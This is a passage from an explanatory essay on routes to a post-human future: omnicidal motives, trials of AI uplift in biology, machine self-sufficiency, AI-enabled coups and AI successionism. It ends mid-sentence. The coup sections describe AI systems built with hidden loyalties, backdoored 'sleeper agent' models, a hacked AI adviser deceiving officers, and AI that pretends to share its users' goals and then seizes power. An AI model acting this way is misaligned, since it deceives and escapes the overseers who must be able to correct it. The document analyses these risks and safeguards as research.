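Another person seems to have helped him much more. The Justice Department alleged that Daniel Park, who shared his views, sent him large amounts of an explosive ingredient and spent two weeks at his house, where the two ran experiments in the garage. AP reported that the men had met in online forums. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested these allegations.

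Bartkus is better evidence of motive than Aum, because his ideology held that no one should survive. But he chose a symbolic target, a fertility clinic, and nothing in the allegations suggests that he tried to make a weapon that could spread.

### Torres on agential risk

The philosopher Émile P. Torres has tried to classify the people who would want no humans left. In the 2016 article *Agential Risks*, Torres argued that a deliberate catastrophe requires an agent as well as a tool, and that researchers had studied the tools (engineered viruses, nuclear weapons, AI) far more closely than the agents. Torres distinguishes "agential terror", or intentional catastrophe, from "agential error", or accidental catastrophe.

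To pick out the dangerous agents, Torres imagines a button that would destroy the world and asks who would press it. Torres's work describes four main kinds of people:

- Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must end so that a better one can follow. Aum belongs here.
- Misguided ethicists reach the same conclusion from a moral theory. A strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might reason that a world without people contains less of it. Bartkus fits this group.
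- Ecoterrorists of the most extreme sort want humanity gone for the sake of other species. The Gaia Liberation Front, a tiny group of the 1990s, openly called for human extinction. Most violent environmentalists want much less, and even Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", aimed to bring down industrial society and not to kill everyone.
- Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons, often rage. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine school gunmen, wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill all of mankind.

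The button makes motive easy to see, but it leaves out the years of planning, the money and probably the colleagues that a real attempt would take. People who can hold an organisation together that long usually want something for its members afterwards, as Asahara did, while those who want nothing afterwards tend to act quickly, and alone or in pairs. This may be why no group with Aum's resources has shared Bartkus's goal.

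AI could weaken that protection. If a model could do the work of a team of specialists, a loner would no longer have to recruit people who might object, make mistakes or go to the police. Torres's categories therefore matter more if AI gives substantial uplift, meaning ability beyond what a person would have with other available tools.

None of the four kinds of attacker particularly wants to leave AI in charge. Apocalyptic believers expect a divine or purified human order to follow, and the others would be content with a planet of plants and animals.

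### Trials of AI help in biology

Researchers have used harmless laboratory tasks, computer exercises and written plans to test whether AI helps people make weapons, because they can't let participants make real ones.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never done biological lab work. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. All ten tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

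That difference could easily be luck. If four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, dividing the ten at random would put at least three of those four in the AI group about 26% of the time. The researchers also helped people who got stuck. The researchers' observations are more informative than the score. An earlier version of the assistant, which could speak and process video, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model mostly avoided this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

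*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, held in the summer of 2025. It randomly divided 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone through tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

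Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

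Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video may show more clearly than text what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. Experts and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which better ones have since replaced. But participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, so in that respect their task was easier than a real attack.

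On computer tasks, models of the same generation made a far larger difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

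Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that the obstacle for novices in 2025 was the lab work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, draws a similar conclusion and adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so the trial can't show how much AI would help an experienced biologist.

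Planning an attack combines the two, and AI has shown less benefit for planning biological attacks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Some used an unreleased AI model and others used an ordinary search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used. Among the 139 people assigned to biology, those with AI did not write materially better plans. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both in new plans and in revisions of old ones, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

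Gupta and colleagues found that AI helped materially only with radiological weapons, and they no longer found this when they retested after adding safeguards. The less pessimistic of two expert panels gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing the intended mass casualties. The scenario's target was at least 100 casualties, so even a successful plan would have been far smaller than an attempt to kill everyone.

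The newest trial is also the weakest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small test in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the Beam model or the Chinese model Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But comparing two models doesn't measure how much either helps beyond the internet alone, and the test included no laboratory work.

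Attacks would not increase in proportion to laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the 153-person trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory skill, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently thought that most obstacles to an attack lie outside the laboratory.

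### What AI companies conclude about their own models

The companies' ratings sound more alarming than the trial results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls this level CB-1 and says it is hard to be sure the model has reached it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it likewise said it was treating the model as ["High capability"] in biology and chemistry.

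These ratings and the trials are compatible. A company that assigns a high rating as a precaution is deciding which safeguards to apply, and it would rather apply them too early than too late. The 2026 models are also more capable than those in the laboratory trials. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher than its predecessors on three of four tests of biological knowledge. But AI already did well on knowledge, and these tests don't measure what a novice can do in a laboratory.

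Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, is more relevant to human extinction. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. No known disease could kill everyone (smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected), so anyone seeking extinction would need something new.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Its expert testers found that the model was good at reviewing research but rarely had new ideas, and that it gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew the subject tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. This is a particular handicap for an attacker working alone, who has no colleague to notice the mistakes.

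The margin may be small. In June, Anthropic described the same judgement about the earlier Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In an outside review, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic keeps strong biology safeguards on the public version and offers the less restricted one to organisations that apply for access.

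### Whether a pathogen could kill everyone

A terrible pandemic is much easier to imagine than one with no survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs its own argument, because people live in scattered places and different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why everyone would fail to adapt.

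Killing every human with a disease would be very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of about 8.3 billion people would leave some 830,000 alive, far more than humanity needs to recover. Because people vary genetically, some would probably be resistant to almost any given infection. An outbreak also slows as the people who would spread it die or stay away from others. Even simple isolation measures can work. In 1918 American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population.

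Disease has helped to drive mammals extinct before. Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, had two native species of rat, and both vanished within about a decade of ship rats arriving in 1899. DNA from museum specimens suggests that the newcomers brought a deadly parasite. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing is at most a side effect, but someone designing a pathogen could aim to kill. If the survivors of such a pathogen were few and far apart, they might then die out from hunger, cold or ordinary illness.

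The rats are a weak precedent, since they lived on one small island and had no means of quarantine. The point about design is stronger, because there has been no deliberately designed pandemic from which to estimate the danger. Informed people disagree widely about the danger. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, skilled general forecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.01%, and specialists put it at about 1%.

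Isolated survivors are the largest obstacle to human extinction by disease alone. Even an attack far more successful than expected would probably leave some, and the attacker would need something able to find them. Only very capable machines could do that after a collapse, and those machines are also the only plausible successors to humanity.

### Whether machines could carry on without people

If a pathogen killed everyone in 2026, a post-human era would begin only if AI systems kept running and pursuing goals. Without such systems, chimpanzees might be the most intelligent beings left, but they would not determine what happened on Earth in any sense Vinge had in mind.

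Without humans, most data centres would stop within days. Coal and gas plants need fuel, grid operators have to balance supply and demand, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when the grid fails. Backup generators at data centres typically hold enough fuel for a few days. A site with its own solar panels and batteries might last for years, until its parts wore out.

How long a surviving group of machines lasted would depend on how many of its failed machines it could replace. If a fifth of the machines failed each year and none were replaced, a tenth would remain after about ten years. If half of those losses were replaced, the group would take about 22 years to shrink to a tenth. To last indefinitely, the machines would have to replace everything that failed, including the equipment that made the replacements.

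Engineers call this property closure. In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself, and asked what share of its own parts the factory could make. The group expected it to make most of its mass from lunar soil but thought it might have to import a few difficult items from Earth, such as computer chips. The group called these "vitamin parts" because the factory would need only a small amount of them to keep running, but if no humans were left, nobody could supply even that.

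Chips are still the hardest part. The most advanced chip factories rely on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can build. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Successors could settle for older, simpler chips, but they would still need mines, refineries, chemical plants and transport, and robots that could repair all of these after a flood or fire.

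Industry has automated parts of this. Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has run a factory where robots assemble other robots, unattended for up to 30 days at a time, but people deliver the parts and fix what breaks. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, and most of them repeat a few movements in workspaces that engineers set up for them. As of late 2026, no country's power grid or chip industry runs without human workers.

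AI is improving faster at design than at physical work. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but that is still far from a robot replacing a failed transformer in the rain. People in the laboratory trials showed the same gap between knowing how to do a task and doing it, and machines without humans would face that gap in every trade at once.

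The machines would have some advantages. They would inherit the world's warehouses, vehicles and spare parts, and could take working equipment from the many factories they did not need. They could manage with a much smaller economy because they would have no people to feed, house or heal. If robots became as versatile as human workers and their number doubled every year, they would grow from today's 4.7 million to more than the world's current workforce in about ten years, and the machines might become self-sufficient well before that. With AI research accelerating, a self-sufficient machine economy could arrive within a decade or two, though nobody has demonstrated even a small one.

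Until AI can keep running without human technicians, a pathogen that killed everyone would leave a world with neither people nor working AI. People who want AI to inherit the Earth would therefore have a reason to wait, but those who only want humanity gone would not. An AI system with goals of its own would still need the technicians, so it would have a reason to help stop the attack.

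## A small group that seizes power with AI

A group that wants to rule needs working machines after it takes power, unlike attackers who want everyone dead. If it seized power with AI, an extreme case of top-down misuse, those machines would remain and could succeed humanity.

The most discussed case comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, but make no claim about how many would try.

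### Why rulers need other people

Dictators have always depended on soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely faced even an attempt. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too, which gives them a good reason to stay out of a coup.

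If AI could do all this work, a new ruler could use machines to break a strike and even to replace the allies who had helped in the coup.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. Each copy of an AI system could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an American worker averages about 1,800. The range is wide because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000. The low end is fewer than the 20 million people who already do research and development worldwide, and the high end is about six workers for every living person.

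These figures depend on AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning. The argument also requires robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers, which do not exist in late 2026. But a coup does not require complete automation, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. A leader might therefore take power long before robots could replace workers, and in the meantime a general strike could still bring down the new government.

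### How one official could take over

Forethought describes three conditions that would make such a coup more likely:

- An organisation replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. For example, a president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and the designers might never settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal.
- Someone builds AI systems with a hidden loyalty. The systems behave normally in tests and in everyday use, but serve that person when it matters.
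- A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves, so nobody else can match their weapons design, hacking or strategy.

All three conditions appear in a fictional example. The US government puts all leading AI development into one organisation, Project Prometheus, and gives a man named Nathan Reeves broad authority to run it. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

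As superintelligence approaches, Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does so, and each generation of systems passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside testers don't detect this because Prometheus is far ahead of everyone else. Soon Reeves secretly controls drones, tanks and communication networks used by the US military. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't countermand the order, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

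Reeves does not set out to become a dictator. His first step looks like ordinary management, but it removes the last people whose help he would have needed and who could have refused. The plan also requires a single project with a large lead and a military that relies on it. If a second developer had equally good AI, its systems could test and monitor those from Prometheus.

There is some experimental evidence that AI models could have hidden loyalties. Forethought cites work on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave in certain circumstances. The bad behaviour survived later safety training. Those experiments do not show that a loyalty could pass unnoticed through several generations of models, as Reeves's plan requires. But someone in his position would be harder to stop than an ordinary employee. Senior leaders often have the authority to override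 security controls, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending AI systems against this kind of tampering.

A plotter could also seize power without relying on hidden loyalties. If one developer's AI had designed most of an army's robots, the robots might share weaknesses, and someone with much better hacking tools could seize many at once. Or the head of a company with automated factories could build a private army of drones without hiring anyone who might report it.

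### Amodei on governments and companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026, Amodei is more worried about governments than about companies like his own. He explains why the people most likely to seize power differ from those most likely to cause destruction. If an attack is much easier to carry out than to stop, many people with little power can do great damage. Seizing power requires overcoming everybody else, so the danger comes from those who are already strong or closest to the best AI.

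He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and fears four uses of it. Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen. AI that could read all the world's electronic communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government. AI companions that had known people for years could shape their opinions. AI could also plan strategy for a ruler, including how best to use the other three. Drones would replace soldiers who might refuse orders, while surveillance and propaganda would make the remaining humans less likely to resist.

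Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Companies have the expertise and computing power, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Much of what they would need to build would be illegal, or at least very suspicious. Reeves avoids this problem because the army openly deploys the robots for him. The danger from AI companies therefore depends partly on whether outsiders could detect a hidden loyalty.

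Some of his advice suits Anthropic, which supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and to use AI for their own defence. But he admits that democracies might turn these tools on their own people. The tools need so few operators that a government could get round the usual safeguards against this. His main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system that might attack the body. Joy made a similar comparison about Drexler's nanotechnological shield.

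### How a dictatorship could become post-human

If the robots keep obeying Reeves, his coup does not begin a post-human era, because a human still decides what happens. The coup could still be a catastrophe. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson argues that a human takeover of the world using AI could plausibly be worse than a takeover by AI itself. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would.

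But Reeves might enhance or upload himself. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death among the past sources of political instability, and a ruler who no longer aged would not need an heir. He would also be commanding machines much more intelligent than he is, and a better mind might help him check their advice. If he became software, he could fill his government with copies of himself that shared his aims, at least at first.

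Amodei thinks AI could bring a century of medical progress in a few years, possibly including much longer lives and greater intelligence. He worries that attempts to make people smarter might also make them more unstable or power-seeking, and he finds some of the risks of uploading "disquieting". But he is writing about the side effects of rapid science, so it is an inference that a coup leader would use these advances on themselves. Longer life alone would not make the era post-human, because a very old dictator with an ordinary mind would govern much as other dictators have. A ruler who became a vastly faster and more capable upload would clearly begin a post-human era.

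A more direct argument that power would pass from Reeves to his AI systems comes from Forethought, which warns that people might stage a coup using systems that only pretend to share their goals. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power for themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup would make it much easier for AI to take over, because the plotter has to trust AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. Reeves relied on an AI adviser to suggest the hidden loyalty and on AI workers to build it. He had already removed the researchers most likely to notice if these systems had aims of their own.

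On the other hand, the commenter says that if AI systems took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, that would be some evidence that they do what people want. The evidence would be weaker if the systems still needed that person's cooperation, because they might be waiting until they no longer needed it.

Reeves might also give up control willingly. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe how organisations could delegate more and more authority to AI because it is effective, especially when they fear falling behind competitors. A dictator with no serious rivals would feel less of that pressure. But he would have dismissed the officials who used to make thousands of smaller decisions, so his AI systems would make those decisions from the start. A post-human era would begin if he lost the ability to overrule them,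 or permanently stopped using it. The claim that a secure dictator would do so is an inference.

The post-human era could also begin when Reeves died. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future. If the systems kept carrying out Reeves's instructions after his death and no living person could change them, machines would decide what happened on Earth. This would be a post-human era even if every machine worked as he had intended.

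Finally, Reeves could let a population he no longer needed die out, as in Drexler's remark about governments and their citizens. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which robots take over almost all valuable work from 2030. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people eventually starve. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that if posthumans ruled the world, ordinary humans would soon die out because they would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

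Neither argument is about a human dictator. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, nobody intends the deaths, and the hungry lack the economic or political power to prevent them. Reeves could decide to feed everyone, and a highly automated economy could probably do so without him giving up much. He might also want his subjects to admire him. We have to add an assumption about his character to conclude that he would let them die.

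Even if everyone else died, Reeves and a few friends would still be in charge. But a group that small might leave no descendants, and its machines could then be left in control of the world by default.

A failed attempt to take power could kill more people than a successful one. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases deadly pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its staff, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die. By then the companies' robots can mine materials and build more robots, so this plague, unlike an ordinary one, leaves behind machines that can keep operating without most of humanity. Whether the era that follows is post-human depends on who or what controls the robots.

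### Rival states and firms

Taking over one country is not enough to decide what happens on Earth. Forethought accepts that coup leaders could keep power permanently only if they dominated the world, because other states could otherwise intervene. But it thinks a country at the forefront of AI might gain that much power.

Experts disagree about whether a small group could use AI to seize the world. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build superintelligence could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. If a democracy built it first, whoever controlled the AI could overthrow the government in a "snap coup". Supporters of a rival "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many jobs without letting one country or company defeat all the others. If they are right, AI might still help someone seize one country, but not the world.

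One argument that a leader could become dominant depends on the pattern of economic growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when both sides are on the same path. If one country is six months ahead of another and output doubles every year, the leader always produces about 1.4 times as much as the follower. But if growth accelerates so that output is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before some fixed date, the ratio rises. It is 1.1 five years before that date, two at six months before, and six at about five weeks before.

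No economy could follow that curve all the way, so the final gap would depend on when growth slowed. The calculation also assumes the follower cannot copy or steal the leader's technology. Open-weight models catch up after a short delay, which is worrying if the danger is a terrorist but makes it harder for someone like Reeves to keep the best AI to himself. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is much higher if only one project develops leading AI, but still serious if several similar projects do.

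Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter conquest. Powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any single moment that seemed to justify a nuclear response. A balance of power between states would not protect their citizens, because several dictators could each use AI to control their own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with none strong enough to conquer the rest. Humans would still rule such a world unless the dictators changed or lost control.

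### Whether the new ruler could stay in power

Political scientists who study coups give some reasons to doubt that AI would make a ruler secure. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilians could lose control of AI-dependent states, draws on research showing that whether military units obey depends partly on visible signs of control and on how much support soldiers expect a coup to have. Rulers need armed forces but also fear them. AI could give a state more power while making its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. For example, if a president replaced the generals with one company's robots, that company's chief executive might become a more dangerous rival than the generals were.

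Plotters could also use AI to exploit soldiers' expectations about whether a coup will succeed. Forethought imagines plotters hacking an AI adviser that most officers use, so that it tells all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Such a coup would not need robots, but the plotters would still depend afterwards on human soldiers, who might discover the trick.

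*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* concludes that a coup staged with the help of AI is probably less likely than a leader already in office consolidating power. AI could help such a leader win elections, prosecute opponents selectively and replace officials who object. Each step might look legal, and there might be no clear moment, such as tanks surrounding the parliament, when people know they have to choose a side.

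### Safeguards and the danger of restricting AI

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Independent auditors would inspect the models and their training data. Different teams would control different stages of development, and a digital fingerprint of each finished model would reveal later tampering. Armies would use AI from several developers and divide command, so that no one person controlled enough robots for a coup. The robots would also have an off switch that did not depend on their AI.

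A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. The authors still think the safeguards would help, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Removing a safeguard that works well and has few drawbacks would also be hard to justify to colleagues.

Robots that follow the law need a way to interpret it in unclear cases. If they defer to whoever wrote their instructions, that person could misuse them. If they defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they rely on their own judgement, a plotter might persuade them with a clever legal argument. Forethought has no complete answer and recommends testing the systems on as many strange cases as possible. Robots that could refuse illegal orders would restore the check that human soldiers provide, but they would also give AI systems some power over human commanders.

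Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Amodei worries that an overreaction to terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. In another of Forethought's examples, a government centralises AI development for national security and gives only a small group, including the president, access to the best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses these tools to take over military robots, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature.

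Forethought's compromise is to give access to several independent groups, and to decide how widely to share each ability according to how dangerous it is:

| AI ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, otherwise many independent groups, including all major political parties |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
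| AI research | Employees from several teams and outside auditors |
| Weapons development | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

Sharing access to the AI with a few trusted groups would do little to help terrorists, provided that each group kept its access secure. It would prevent a coup only if the groups were truly independent. If a president could dismiss the auditors, appoint the overseers and threaten the companies, these groups might be unable to use the AI against him.

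## Proposals to hand the world to AI

Reeves, the fictional coup leader, wanted AI to keep him in power, but some real people want AI itself to hold power, and a few of them would accept human extinction to achieve that. Their view is usually called AI successionism. Torres quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines successionists as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir" and that it is wrong to suppress the machines, or even to align them with human values.

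The fourth premise of the misuse argument is that something capable will be left to succeed humanity. Successionists matter to this premise because they would want a machine successor running before humans gave up control. Aum Shinrikyo and the Palm Springs bomber had no such successor in mind.

### What the advocates want for humans

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the most powerful person associated with the view, but the evidence about him is second-hand. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has told the story repeatedly, most recently in an interview broadcast on 1 December 2026, which the Chinese business site Huxiu translated in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). At his birthday party in Napa Valley, Musk told Page that the future must still have humans in it and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk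 says this exchange finally prompted him to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He is therefore hardly a neutral witness, but the physicist Max Tegmark also describes Page making the charge in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

Torres's Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* collects statements by Page and others. It attributes to Page the view that digital life is the "natural and desirable" next stage of cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly turn out well if people leave digital minds free. The wording comes from Tegmark's summary of Page's beliefs, in which Page opposes holding the machines back but does not call for humans to die out.

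Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said that succession to AI was inevitable. Truthdig quotes him as saying that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. He accepts that humans might disappear but doesn't call for it. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which David A. Price counts Sutton among the "cheerful apocalyptics", who see no great problem if machines surpass us. Sutton has since put his view more mildly, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the successors could be AI systems or AI-augmented humans.

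Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep growing into new kinds of ability and experience. An AI that merely defeated humanity would not qualify. NonZero Newsletter (2026) lists "Succession scenarios to avoid" among the topics of his January 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright.

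The roboticist Hans Moravec was blunter than any of them. In 1989 he wrote that he had "cheerfully" concluded that humanity was in its last century, and he suggested ways to speed up its end. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, is much less direct. One issue of its newsletter calls human flourishing a core value, while another says the movement "isn't human-centric" so long as consciousness flourishes. Its best-known thinker, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues that humans are poorly adapted to other planets, so some other form of life will have to settle the stars. His argument supports sending machines into space but doesn't address who should run the Earth.

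### Musk's "biological bootloader" post

Musk presents himself as Page's opponent, so many people were startled when he seemed to change sides. In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts, Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. By April 2025 he was writing that it increasingly looked as if humans were just that. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

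*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces Musk's post, which had over five million views, and some of the responses. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had revealed his real views. Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more cautious, reporting that he had recast an old warning as a possible success while still worrying about safety.

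The post calls the spread of superintelligence a success but does not mention what happens to people afterwards. The bootloader metaphor is ambiguous too. A bootloader hands over control within seconds, which fits Marcus's reading, but it stays on the machine because the computer needs it at every restart.

Musk does not seem to have answered these critics directly, but two later interviews make his position clearer. On 20 October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not expect to stay in control of minds a million times more capable than their own. Such minds would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance, according to the translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In the December interview the host asked him about the bootloader idea. Musk repeated that machine intelligence would vastly exceed the biological kind, but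 said that humans should not step aside. He wants people to remain as a last safeguard because nobody knows how robust digital intelligence is. He prefers the future in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where friendly superintelligent machines look after humans and help them thrive.

Marcus's reading therefore goes too far if it means Musk wants humans gone, but Musk does expect a post-human era. In the *Culture*, people live long and pleasant lives while machines make most of the important decisions. Musk and Page may disagree mainly about whether it matters that humans are still there, and less about who will be in charge.

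### Whether being biological matters morally

Page's charge of speciesism borrows a word that philosophers such as Peter Singer use about the treatment of animals. The argument is that a being matters morally because of what its mind can feel, want and understand. Neurons have no special moral standing, so a silicon mind with the same capacities would matter just as much. On this view, someone who puts humans first merely because they are human makes the same sort of mistake as a racist.

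Many people who reject successionism could accept that a silicon mind matters as much as a human one, and that it would be wrong to torture a machine for fun if it came to have feelings. But this equality protects humans as well as machines, and gives neither a reason to make way for the other. To argue for succession, Page would also need to claim that machines are better, or that humans have no right to prefer the company of other humans.

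The philosopher Bernard Williams defended that preference in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after fair consideration, that the world would be better without us. Williams thought that a human who was persuaded to help them would have missed something, and that the right question to ask them was which side they were on. Musk asked Page nearly the same question.

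Out of this kind of loyalty, parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, and we don't accuse them of believing that the stranger's child is worth less. But we would object if they burned down the stranger's house to keep their own child warm. Loyalty can therefore justify refusing to be replaced, but it is a much weaker excuse for enslaving conscious machines. It also gives the machines no reason to spare us, since they could be loyal to their own kind too. In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) writes to future AI systems and tries to give them reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on being human.

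### Derek Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller assumes in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", a 2017 paper in the journal *Bioethics*, that people will be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose. He concludes in the abstract, which Truthdig quotes, that "we should engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives.

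The argument from that assumption to that conclusion runs roughly as follows:

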